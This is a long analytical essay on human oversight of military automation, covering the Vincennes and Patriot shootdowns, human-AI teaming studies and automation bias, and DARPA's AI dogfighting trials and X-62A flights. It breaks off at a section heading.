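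Rogers had part of that minute only because he let the Airbus come closer than 13 miles, the maximum distance from which an aircraft can launch the Maverick missiles he was worried about. His own missiles took 38 seconds from the turn of the key to impact, and the Airbus covered about four miles in that time. To hit it at 13 miles instead of 8, he would have had to turn the key roughly a minute sooner, because the Airbus took 47 seconds to fly those five miles and his missiles would have had further to go.

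### Correct data and a mistaken crew

The recordings show an aircraft climbing steadily to 13,500 feet at about 380 knots, inside its 20-mile-wide airway, and answering identification challenges with a civilian code. Most of the crew in the control room believed that an F-14 was diving at them. Several remembered altitudes between 6,000 and 8,000 feet, and two remembered speeds of about 450 knots.

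The crew probably mistook the Airbus for an F-14 because of a stray signal. On a separate device, the identification supervisor saw a military code that US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s, but the Airbus was not sending that code. He had aimed the device at Bandar Abbas, and it did not follow a moving aircraft unless he adjusted it by hand, so it may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. He announced an F-14, and another operator labelled the track as an F-14 on the large screen. The main computer never recorded the military code for this track.

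Other information was also misleading or weak. A standing order made every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". The airliner was 27 minutes late, so it did not match the timetable aboard the Vincennes. It did not answer the warnings, but those on the military frequency were useless to an airliner. Those the Vincennes sent on the civil frequency addressed an "unknown aircraft" by course and speed, without quoting the code it was transmitting. Only the last civil warning, sent by USS Sides, mentioned a code. When one officer stood up and suggested that it might be a commercial flight, Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

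The altitude error is harder to explain. An operator repeatedly told the command team that the aircraft was descending, and was shouting by the end, although his own console would have shown it climbing. Crist cited "scenario fulfilment", the idea that a tired, frightened person who is certain of the situation may misread whatever contradicts it. The officer advising Rogers on air threats accepted the reports without checking his screen. He told the inquiry that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". Reading the altitude twice would have taken a few seconds, so lack of time cannot fully explain the error.

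Confusion over track numbers may have contributed. The Vincennes first called the airliner 4474, then adopted 4131, the number used by the Sides. At 06:51 a British warship used 4474 on the shared data link for a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away. A minute later a Vincennes operator called up 4474 for five seconds, and the recorded speed was 448 knots. Some later analysts have argued that crew members were reading data on the wrong aircraft. The speed matches what two of them remembered, but the recordings cannot show what anyone noticed or repeated.

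Human approval also took more than one step. An operator asked more than 20 times for a radar to illuminate the target, but the system did not assign one because the officer supervising the air defence had not completed the authorisation. That officer, who had not finished qualifying for the post, kept pressing "engage" without first selecting a weapon. The software enforced the firing procedure strictly, but the procedure did not require anyone to compare the reported descent with the recorded altitude.

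Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and collected accurate data. He accepted that the crew had made mistakes but found none of their conduct culpable, and he placed the main responsibility on Iran, whose boats had started the fight. He also doubted that correct information would have changed the outcome, because an attacker could use a civilian code, fly in an airway or approach at that height. By this reasoning, almost nothing in the data could have saved an airliner that kept its course and did not reply. Crist agreed that Rogers had decided correctly on the information he had, but thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". The captain of the Sides, about 18 miles away, had judged the aircraft no threat, though it was not flying toward his ship.

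The crew's version had meanwhile reached Washington. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Crowe had first announced that the plane was diving, at more than 500 miles an hour and outside its usual corridor. According to the newspaper's *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, when he and the defense secretary, Frank Carlucci, released the findings, they promised changes to the Aegis displays and psychological testing for operators. Nobody faced disciplinary action, and the cover memo to the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) directed Crist to withdraw an administrative censure he had issued.

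### Patriot's misclassifications in 2003

The crew of the Vincennes did not use correct information from their computer, whereas Patriot crews in Iraq 15 years later twice acted on incorrect information from theirs.

On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission. As it began to descend, its path matched the Patriot system's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them, sent an identification challenge and got no reply. They acted within the rules when they fired, killing both men in the Tornado instantly.

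The British inquiry, summarised in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found a long list of contributory factors:

- The Army had programmed Patriot with broad criteria covering anti-radiation missiles from around the world, instead of narrower ones based on what Iraq had.
- The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure, which the cockpit did not display.
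- A second, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used might have identified the Tornado, but the battery did not have it loaded.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring unit and little idea of what else was in the air.

The crew had about a minute to decide, and had trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. The British board considered the crew fully trained, but to recognise generic threats rather than to spot false alarms. FlightGlobal, citing a separate US Central Command report, described them as newly trained. Both may be true, since a fully trained crew can still have little experience.

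Commanders then tried to give themselves time to check a target before firing. They left Patriot in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so that none could fire until someone made it ready. Hawley describes how this failed. Electromagnetic interference produced a false track, which the system classified as a ballistic missile. The officer directing several batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. He either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries below him were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker, searching for the nonexistent ballistic missile, found a US Navy F/A-18. The missile killed the pilot, Nathan White, who according to The Register (2004) was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk.

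In this second case, human control depended on two people understanding a switch in the same way. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought the recommendation relied on hindsight, and that the crews in both incidents had done what the Army trained them to do.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, took a similar view of the training. It found that Patriot's operating procedure was "largely automatic", which suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for a war in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles. The board also blamed the poor performance of the encrypted identification system and weak links between air-defence units, and called for more operator control over major actions.

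The Board's figures show why trust was a poor guide. Patriot fired on friendly aircraft only twice in 41,000 sorties, but those were two of its 11 engagements, and the other nine were against missiles. When real targets are this rare, even a very low error rate can produce a large share of false alarms. But the Board judged all nine missile engagements successful or probably successful, and none of those missiles caused damage or deaths. A crew that doubted every warning might have let a missile through.

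According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged in a briefing that earlier exercises had shown too low a rate of positive identification. The Army recommended operating Patriot manually and avoiding isolated batteries.

### Why supervising is harder than operating

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked researchers how to keep a crew alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, whose laboratory took up the question, doubts that anyone can do so reliably. An operator who engages targets by hand has to keep track of the airspace to make each decision. A supervisor mostly watches the system make correct decisions, so attention fades and checking begins to seem pointless. When something goes wrong, the supervisor has only that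 one minute to work out what is happening and decide whether the system's assessment is wrong.

Reliability makes this worse because crews see fewer errors to learn from. The supervisor needs to know how the computer classifies targets and where it tends to fail, which is a different skill from following a drill. Hawley argues that a system with a poorly trained crew is fully automated in practice, whatever authority the crew has on paper. He warned the Army of this in an unpublished 1992 paper, so he has a stake in the explanation, but the two official inquiries also criticised training that taught crews to trust the system.

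The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had set out the underlying argument in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper about industrial plants. Designers often automate because they regard people as unreliable, but they leave people the tasks they cannot work out how to automate. These are usually monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails. People are bad at monitoring a process in which little happens, as Fitts's group had already warned, and an alarm does not solve the problem, because somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. Taking over requires skill, which operators lose without practice, and it tends to happen under abnormal conditions, when they need more skill than usual.

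Bainbridge also argued that when a computer makes decisions because it is faster or considers more information than a person can, the operator cannot repeat its reasoning in time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. The Tornado's symbol looked acceptable because the object was descending towards the battery and had not answered the challenge. Bainbridge drew on industrial experience and earlier research on attention and skill. Later experiments have tested how readily people accept a machine's mistakes.

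Her argument fits the Patriot case much better than the Vincennes, whose crew were overloaded and busy operating the system. The Vincennes crew might have spared the airliner if they had trusted their computer more, and the Patriot crew might have spared the Tornado if they had trusted theirs less. People launched the missiles in both cases, so having a human in the loop did not prevent either shootdown. The Vincennes crew needed somebody to compare spoken reports with the recorded altitude, while the Patriot crew needed information from outside their own computer.

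Hawley does not conclude that people should approve every shot, because they would be too slow against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, and a crew that interfered too much could be as dangerous as one that trusted the system too much. He wants crews to use difficult cases to learn where the system can and cannot be trusted. Bainbridge had argued that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. After 2003 the Army began covering false classifications in its courses and taught operators to question the computer. But in 2017 Hawley reported that the Army had not lengthened training much, that it still moved people on before they became proficient, and that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

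## Whether human and machine together do better than either alone

### The Third Offset

The Patriot and Aegis shootdowns gave armed forces reason to doubt that adding a person makes an automated system safe. Even so, about a decade after Patriot's failures in Iraq, the Pentagon began building a strategy around people and machines working together. Robert Work, the US deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, was its chief advocate and called it the Third Offset.

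An offset is a way to deter a strong enemy without matching the size of its forces. Work (2015), in *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, a speech at a Washington think tank, described two earlier offsets. In the 1950s the United States threatened to use battlefield nuclear weapons against a larger Soviet army. This threat became hard to believe once the Soviet Union had a comparable nuclear arsenal, so in the 1970s the Pentagon turned to precision-guided conventional weapons. By 2015 Russia and China were spending heavily to catch up in guided weapons, so Work wanted a new advantage.

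According to Work, 18 months of Pentagon reviews kept returning to the same theme, "human-machine collaboration and combat teaming". He used "collaboration" for software that helps a person decide and "combat teaming" for people fighting alongside uncrewed vehicles. He acknowledged that this was a bet. Members of the Defense Science Board believed AI had reached a turning point, he said, but could not prove it scientifically. Defense One's *DOD's Third Offset Strategy* (2016) quotes him as saying that the strategy "basically hypothesizes" a new era of teaming.

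In *Remarks by Deputy Secretary Work on Third Offset Strategy*, a speech in Brussels in April 2016, Work conceded that most of the important technology now came from commercial companies and that rivals would copy it quickly. If everyone can buy similar software, any lasting advantage has to come from the people who use it and how they organise themselves. Breaking Defense (2015) described American personnel as the one advantage that China could not simply copy or steal.

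Work also promised in Brussels that "the human is always first" and that AI would not make independent decisions to use lethal force. He was therefore claiming both that people and machines would fight better together and that people would keep the lethal decisions. These claims don't conflict as long as the person improves the result. If the machine does better alone, keeping the person in charge makes the result worse, and someone has to decide whether to accept that.

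### Centaur chess

The popular evidence for teaming came from chess. Robert Work's account of it begins in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Kasparov then promoted matches in which players could consult a computer, and in 2005 two amateurs won an open "freestyle" tournament, which the UK Ministry of Defence cited in its 2018 concept note, JCN 1/18. Chess players call such a partnership a centaur. *Human-Machine Combat Teaming* (Scharre, 2015) applied the idea to combat as "centaur warfighting".

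Kasparov attributed the amateurs' win to their method. They ran several chess programs, knew where each was weak, and had them analyze the important positions more deeply. He concluded that a good process could make up for weaker players and ordinary computers. Work described a simpler arrangement, reported in Defense News' *Human machine collaboration could be key to offset strategy* (2015), in which a computer runs through the possibilities and presents them to a human, who then uses them. A staff officer who picks from a ranked list fits Work's description, but does not direct the computer's analysis as the amateurs did.

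The chess example is also out of date. In 2005 the best programs already beat almost everyone, but they still misjudged some kinds of position that a good player could recognise. Later programs lost most of these weaknesses. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone and beat a leading program over 100 games without losing one. In top correspondence chess, which allows computer help, nearly every game is now a draw. A person who overrules a modern chess program in an ordinary game will usually make the move worse, so the symbiosis that Licklider expected to be temporary has proved temporary in chess.

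Defenders of teaming reply that war is much less bounded than chess. A chess program can play millions of practice games under the real rules and always learns who won, but military software has to learn from old wars, exercises and simulations. In war, the enemy also hides, lies and brings new weapons, and the two sides may not agree afterwards on who won.

This reply is good for campaign planning but weaker for recognising a type of aircraft in a photograph, a task with a right answer and plenty of examples to learn from. It also shows only that machines have weaknesses in war. People might share those weaknesses or fail to notice when the machine is failing, and then the pair would do no better than the machine alone.

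### What a working team needs

*Human-AI Teaming*, a 2021 study by a National Academies committee for the US Air Force, observed that people generally assume a human-AI team will be more effective than a human or an AI alone. The committee thought this assumption would be false unless the people could understand and predict the AI system, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions from its input, and control it in time.

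Suppose a headquarters officer uses software to route a supply convoy, and it recommends a road that crosses a bridge. The officer and the software need compatible pictures of the situation, which researchers call shared situation awareness. They divide it into three levels, which *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes as perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean and projecting what will happen next. If the officer knows that shelling damaged the bridge this morning but the software is using an older photograph, they disagree at the first level, and the software's predictions about the journey are unreliable.

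Transparency would mean the software shows the date of the photograph, so the officer can notice the problem. Trust matched to reliability would mean the officer accepts the software's travel times, which are usually right, but checks its information on bridges, which is often out of date. Control in time would mean changing the route before the convoy reaches the junction. A headquarters could have all three and still send the convoy to the broken bridge.

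The committee found plenty of research on what makes a good team, but nobody had built a computational model of human-AI teams or measured how much each factor contributed. A project manager with enough money for either better displays or more training could not look up which would help more. The committee also pointed out that a team's performance is not the sum of its members' performances. A commander therefore cannot judge how well the software and its operators will work together from good scores on separate tests.

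The more autonomous software is, the harder it is for people to match their trust to its reliability. Lou and colleagues note that an AI agent can revise its plan while carrying it out, and that a software update, a new tool or a changed memory can alter how the "same" agent behaves from one task to the next. An officer may learn from experience that a route planner predicts travel times reliably, but an update can make that experience obsolete. Their paper is a theoretical commentary with no experiment, but armies that update their software every few weeks will face this problem even if the rest of the theory is wrong.

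### What the experiments found

The best evidence on whether people and AI do better together than either does alone comes from pooling many experiments. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) collected 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They converted 370 comparisons from these experiments to a common scale, Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations.

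Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI teams outperformed people working alone by an average of 0.64 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average team would do better than roughly 74 of 100 unaided people. But teams did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by an average of 0.23 standard deviations.

The same three researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), using almost entirely different studies.

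| | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Team against people alone (95% interval) | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Team against the better of the two (95% interval) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The newer review covers more papers, but only 171 of its 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, so the last row is based on a small part of the evidence. AI agents also did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, the review found the same pattern with much more capable AI.

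Both reviews probably make teams look slightly worse than they are, because they compare the team with the better of two noisy scores, the human's and the machine's, and that score tends to overstate true performance. The effect should be small when one performs far better than the other.

The team's results depended heavily on whether the people or the AI performed better alone. In the 2024 review, the team beat both by 0.46 when people alone beat the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one set of experiments, which used the same design and equally accurate software.

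| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

If we assume that the people and the software make their mistakes independently, arithmetic helps explain the reversal. In 100 hotel reviews, only the software is right in about 33 and only the person in about 15. Someone who cannot tell these cases apart does best to accept the software's answer every time. In 100 bird photographs, only the person is right in about 22 and only the software in about 14. The person starts at 81 per cent and needs to recognise some of those 14 cases to do better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the advice.

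This is awkward for armed forces, which have most reason to buy software for tasks it does better than their people. On those tasks, giving a person the final decision tends to make the pair less accurate than the software alone, though still more accurate than the person alone. If the law or a commander requires a person to decide anyway, it is fairer to compare the team with an unaided person, and by that comparison the teams did well. Average accuracy also counts every mistake equally. Few people would want to remove a reviewer who wrongly rejects ten valid targets but stops one strike on a school, even though that reviewer lowers the score.

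Teams also did worse than the better partner when they chose among fixed options (−0.27), but somewhat better when they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image (+0.19). The second figure comes from only 34 comparisons, and its confidence interval includes zero. Approving or rejecting a target resembles choosing among fixed options, while drafting a plan resembles the creative tasks.

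In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 review, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned each side its own part of the task in advance. Their average result was positive (+0.22) but far too uncertain to rely on. The 2026 review found that dividing the work was associated with better results against both benchmarks. The researchers warn that experiments which divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways, so the finding is a reason to test dividing the work rather than proof that it helps.

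### Who follows wrong advice

People working with a machine lose accuracy when they accept its mistakes and when they reject its good advice. Researchers studying military decision aids have worried mainly about the first. Mary Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot turned engineering researcher, argued in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004) that people tend to stop looking for contrary evidence once a computer has offered a solution, and that time pressure makes this worse. She advised against high levels of automation in command and control, where conditions change and no decision aid is perfectly reliable. She preferred to automate the monotonous work and keep the operator actively involved in decisions.

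Twenty years later, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) looked for causes of automation bias beyond the individual user in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They used Tesla drivers as an example of users who expect too much, Airbus and Boeing to show differences in design, and the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis to show how organisations teach people to treat automation. They concluded that a human in the loop cannot prevent every accident. Case studies like these can show that an organisation's habits matter, but not how much, since the Army and the Navy differ in many other ways.

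Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 10 seconds, or 7 in the harder rounds, to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then usually received advice from a supposed AI system or human analyst and could change their answer. The experiment randomized whether the advice was right and whether its source was described as extensively tested or still in testing.

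People with very little background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that people learn its limits as they gain more knowledge. People who had done well in the practice rounds also changed their answers less often.

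These percentages measure how much people relied on the advice. Changing a wrong answer to a right one counts the same as the reverse, so a lower figure is not necessarily better. Horowitz and Kahn did find that, among people who had done badly during practice, those with more AI background used the advice more accurately (nearly 70 per cent, against about 50).

Most of those participants would never use a military system. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the answer, cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3 per cent of the time, compared with 18.2 per cent for civilians. Both figures are estimates adjusted for practice scores,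 sex, age and attitudes to AI.

This is encouraging, and Kahn and colleagues describe it as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. But they cannot say that military education caused the difference between cadets and civilians, because the civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. The cadets were also much better at the task, with 77 per cent correct during practice against the civilians' 52 per cent, and statistical adjustment may not fully remove the effect of that gap. Some of the paper's figures are also inconsistent, with rates of changing answers about twice as high in its tables as in its text.

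Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which would mean that training had not reduced excessive distrust, but this figure is doubtful. They say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But the 236 cadets had five easier rounds each and received AI advice in about 44 per cent of them, or roughly 519 rounds, and the total given in the paper is 516. That total therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant. If so, a cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and kept the same answer would count as rejecting correct advice. This problem probably does not explain the cadets' resistance to wrong advice, because they had more right answers to be talked out of.

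Neither aircraft experiment could test the other half of automation bias, which is missing what the machine fails to report. In a 1999 laboratory study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students monitoring a simulated flight with an automated aid missed far more of the events that the aid failed to flag than students who watched the same gauges without one. An officer reviewing a list of recommended targets is in a similar position, because the list shows what the software has found but does not prompt the officer to look for an ambulance that the software missed.

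### How errors get past a reviewer

The number of mistakes that reach the battlefield depends on how many recommendations the machine makes, how often it is wrong and how often reviewers catch its errors. In a hypothetical example, software makes 1,000 recommendations a day and 5 per cent of them are wrong. If reviewers catch 60 per cent of those 50 errors, 20 still get through each day.

The headquarters then doubles the output to 2,000 recommendations with the same staff. If four reviewers work eight hours each, they now have 58 seconds for each recommendation instead of 115. The software still gets 5 per cent wrong, or 100 recommendations. With less time, the reviewers catch only 40 per cent of these errors, so 60 pass.

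| | 1,000 a day | 2,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 50 | 100 |
| Caught by reviewers | 30 | 40 |
| Passed | 20 | 60 |

Output has doubled and the number of errors that get through has tripled, though the software's error rate has not changed. To bring that number back to 20 at the higher volume and lower catch rate, the software's error rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 1.7 per cent. Testing the software alone would not reveal the problem. A rule requiring a person to approve every recommendation would not catch it either, because a person still approves them all.

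Reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors even if volume doesn't rise. On the original day, 950 recommendations are correct. If reviewers wrongly reject a tenth of those, they make 95 mistaken rejections and 30 justified ones, so about three in four of their objections are wrong. Colleagues will start to see the reviewers as an obstacle, and the reviewers may learn to object less. Better software makes this worse, because it leaves fewer real errors to find. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review of the research in which people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

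Real catch rates in military headquarters could be higher or lower than these. The example also assumes that all errors are equally easy to spot. If reviewers catch the obvious errors and miss the plausible ones, the remaining errors will be the ones that look most like good targets.

### Remedies

The remedy designers propose most often is to have the AI explain itself. In the 2024 review, Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference to team performance. In the 2026 review, experiments with explanations showed larger gains over people working alone, perhaps because generative AI explains itself better or because those experiments differed in some other way.

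An explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. If the software labels a building a command post and cites "suspicious vehicle activity", the reviewer has a reason to agree but no way to check it. A photograph that gives the date and marks the vehicles would let the reviewer see that they are delivery vans. Kahn and colleagues cite research that favours designs like this, which prompt users to verify the output themselves.

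Confidence displays also made no significant difference in the 2024 review. In the nine-country experiment, describing the AI as extensively tested raised the rate at which people changed their answers by less than two percentage points. The cadets responded more to such descriptions, changing their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when a source was described as well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-calibrated trust, but the experimenters had made the advice equally accurate in both cases. The cadets could not have known this, and in service it would be sensible to prefer a tested system. Still, the result means that an overstated confidence score could mislead trained officers more than untrained civilians.

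Two other remedies, delaying the advice and asking people for their own judgement first, are meant to make them think before they accept an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested both, along with a version in which users had to request the advice, with 199 people choosing ingredients to make meals healthier. Together, the three designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than showing the advice with an explanation did. Users liked them less, which matters because people under pressure look for ways around a system that annoys them.

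A forced delay suits work in which waiting does little harm, such as reviewing a fixed installation, but not responding to a missile warning. Where delay is possible, much of its benefit may come from limiting how many recommendations a reviewer handles in a day, which would directly address the fall from 115 seconds to 58.

The evidence that training helps is mixed. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000), in *Automation Bias and Errors*, taught some participants about automation bias before a simulated flight. They followed fewer wrong instructions but were just as likely to miss events that the aid had failed to report. Having two people monitor the system instead of one reduced neither kind of error. The West Point result is consistent with education helping people resist wrong advice. In the nine-country results, however, people with a moderate AI background relied on the advice more than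 people with almost none. That comparison is between different people, not the same people before and after training, but it suggests that a short introductory course could make officers more trusting. Hawley's proposal to train Patriot crews on the cases their system gets wrong seems a better use of the time.

Asking reviewers to make their own judgement first probably has the best rationale, because they have to look at the evidence before the machine's answer can influence what they see. In both aircraft experiments, every participant judged first, so the results cannot show how much this helped. They may also understate how often people follow wrong advice from a system that shows its answer immediately.

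If officers must analyse all 2,000 cases before seeing the recommendations, the software saves them very little time. A headquarters could instead have officers judge a random tenth of the cases before seeing the recommendations, and insert some deliberately wrong recommendations, much as airports insert fake images of weapons to test their X-ray screeners. Neither step would catch most of the remaining errors, but the headquarters could measure what share of errors its officers catch, and slow down when that share began to fall.

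## AI pilots and uncrewed wingmen, 2019 to 2026

In most experiments on human-AI teams, the software gives advice and a person decides. Since 2019 the US military has been developing a different division of work for air combat, where software flies the aircraft and a person tells it what to achieve. DARPA (2019) wanted AI to take over lower-order work so that pilots could direct teams of uncrewed aircraft. That plan required software that could fly a fighter well and pilots who would trust it.

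DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE) started building trust in AI with dogfighting, in which pilots who can see each other manoeuvre for a shot. According to *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024), fighting beyond visual range has gradually become the main type of air combat. But human pilots master close-range manoeuvres before they move on to harder missions, and ACE took the same approach with AI.

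### How an agent learns to dogfight

A reinforcement-learning agent learns manoeuvres without anyone writing them out. It tries actions in a simulator, receives a numerical reward, and changes so that actions with high rewards become more likely. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021) describe how they trained such an agent for Lockheed Martin in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*.

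The simulator gave the agent its own position, speed and attitude, and those of its opponent, 50 times per simulated second. The agent then set the throttle and control surfaces of a simulated F-16. It did damage whenever the opponent was inside a two-degree cone in front of its nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away. The damage per second was (3,000 − d) / 2,500, where d is the distance in feet, which gives 1 unit at 500 feet and 0.5 at 1,750. An aircraft lost if it ran out of health or dropped below 1,000 feet, and a fight still undecided after 300 seconds was a draw.

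An untrained agent moving the controls at random will hardly ever point its nose at another fighter, so it would learn little if it were rewarded only for damage. The engineers therefore used reward shaping, which means adding smaller rewards and penalties for steps towards the goal. The agent lost points in proportion to the angle between its nose and the opponent, so even a slight turn towards the opponent reduced the penalty. It also lost points for flying low: about 0.03 at 1,400 feet, 2 at 1,300 and nearly 4 at 1,200. This taught it to keep a margin above the 1,000-foot floor.

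The learning used two kinds of neural network. An "actor" chose actions, and a "critic" estimated how much reward would eventually follow from an action in a given situation. Training moved the actor towards actions with high estimates. The aim was to maximise the expected total of r + αH, where r is the reward at each moment, H measures how varied the agent's choices are, and α sets the weight given to variety. Without the αH term, an agent can settle on the first tactic that works and never find a better one.

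Pope and colleagues trained three specialists this way. One learned to hold a position behind the opponent, while the other two learned to shoot from any angle, one of them more aggressively at close range. Another network chose among them ten times a second. The agent first fought simple scripted opponents. Once it was winning more than half its fights, the engineers added harder ones, including earlier versions of the agent. Training a specialist took up to a month.

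The team also found that the same trained network gave slightly different answers, by about a millionth, when it ran on a different type of graphics processor. Over thousands of control inputs, these differences sometimes turned a win into a loss. The engineers fixed this by cutting off the extra decimal places, but the problem suggests that an air force should retest an AI pilot whenever it changes the onboard computer.

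### AlphaDogfight

Eight companies entered agents in DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, which explored whether AI could learn basic fighter manoeuvres (DeMay, White and colleagues, *AlphaDogfight Trials*, 2022). Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, won the final in August 2020. Its agent then beat an experienced F-16 pilot, call sign "Banger", 5–0 (DARPA, *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis*, 2020). Lockheed's agent, the runner-up, also beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0, so the result did not depend on one company's method.

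The contest suited the machines in several ways. They received the opponent's exact position, speed and attitude and never had to search for it, while Banger had to track the other aircraft through a virtual-reality headset. The simulation modeled the gun using only angle and distance, which rewarded the steady aim that computers are good at. Each fight was one against one, with no missiles and no third aircraft to identify.

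Heron's agent also used a tactic that pilots avoid. It flew straight at its opponent while firing and turned away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision, according to the Center for Public Integrity. Pilots in training may not face off like this or come within 500 feet of each other, partly because a fighter that destroys another at such short range may fly into the wreckage. Banger, who had watched the earlier rounds, took evasive action and lasted longer, but he never fired a shot.

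Colonel Dan Javorsek, who ran the programme, told Fortune (2020) that the results came with "plenty of caveats and disclaimers". The results are good evidence that software can outfly a skilled person when it knows exactly where everything is, but they have no bearing on whether it can identify the other aircraft, which the crew of the Vincennes and the Patriot system failed to do.

### The X-62A

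In December 2022 DARPA moved its agents to the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that experimental software could fly it. DefenseScoop (2024) counted 21 test flights by September 2023. Engineers often changed the software overnight and flew the new version in the morning, according to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. They altered more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical code. Two pilots stayed in the cockpit and could switch the AI off.

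In September 2023 the X-62A fought an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The test team began with defensive manoeuvres, went on to offensive ones, and finished with the two aircraft flying nose to nose, coming within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The Washington Times (2024) noted that neither DARPA nor the Air Force Research Laboratory said who won. It also reported that the agents on the X-62A had to follow the rules that keep pilots safe, which the 2020 simulator agent had not been trained to do.

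Safety pilots offer limited protection at these speeds. If 1,200 miles per hour was the aircraft's closing speed, they would have covered the last 2,000 feet in just over a second. A pilot who notices an error at that distance has almost no time to correct it, so software has to enforce some of the limits.

One way to do this is with a control barrier function, a rule that restricts an aircraft more tightly as it nears a limit. Suppose the limit is a minimum altitude, and the rule lets the aircraft descend each second by at most a tenth of its remaining height above that minimum. At 2,000 feet above the minimum, the aircraft may descend at up to 200 feet per second, but at 500 feet above it, the most it may descend is 50 feet per second. The software passes on any command that follows the rule and adjusts any command that breaks it. Auto GCAS, by contrast, does nothing until the last moment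 and then takes over completely. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, a 2026 paper on software of this kind, reports that the software passed all 14 test points on the X-62A in September 2024, including some in which a pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. A human was flying in those tests, so they did not measure how well an AI pilot fights within the limits.

The X-62A also left out much of what makes combat difficult. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper by a military test pilot, points out that the aircraft did not integrate real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative adversaries. Later US programmes are meant to add several aircraft and incomplete information.

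ACE researchers tried to measure trust as well as flying skill. According to Johns Hopkins APL, which advised them, test pilots rode in the back seat of an L-29 jet trainer fitted with sensors that recorded their physical responses, while another pilot flew the combat manoeuvres and played the part of the AI. This let the researchers safely study how people react to an aircraft they do not control. But g-forces or effort can raise a pilot's pulse as well as distrust can, and a calm pilot may be trusting the software too much. A better test would be whether pilots intervene when the software is wrong and leave it alone when it is right.

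### Centaur on the Gripen E

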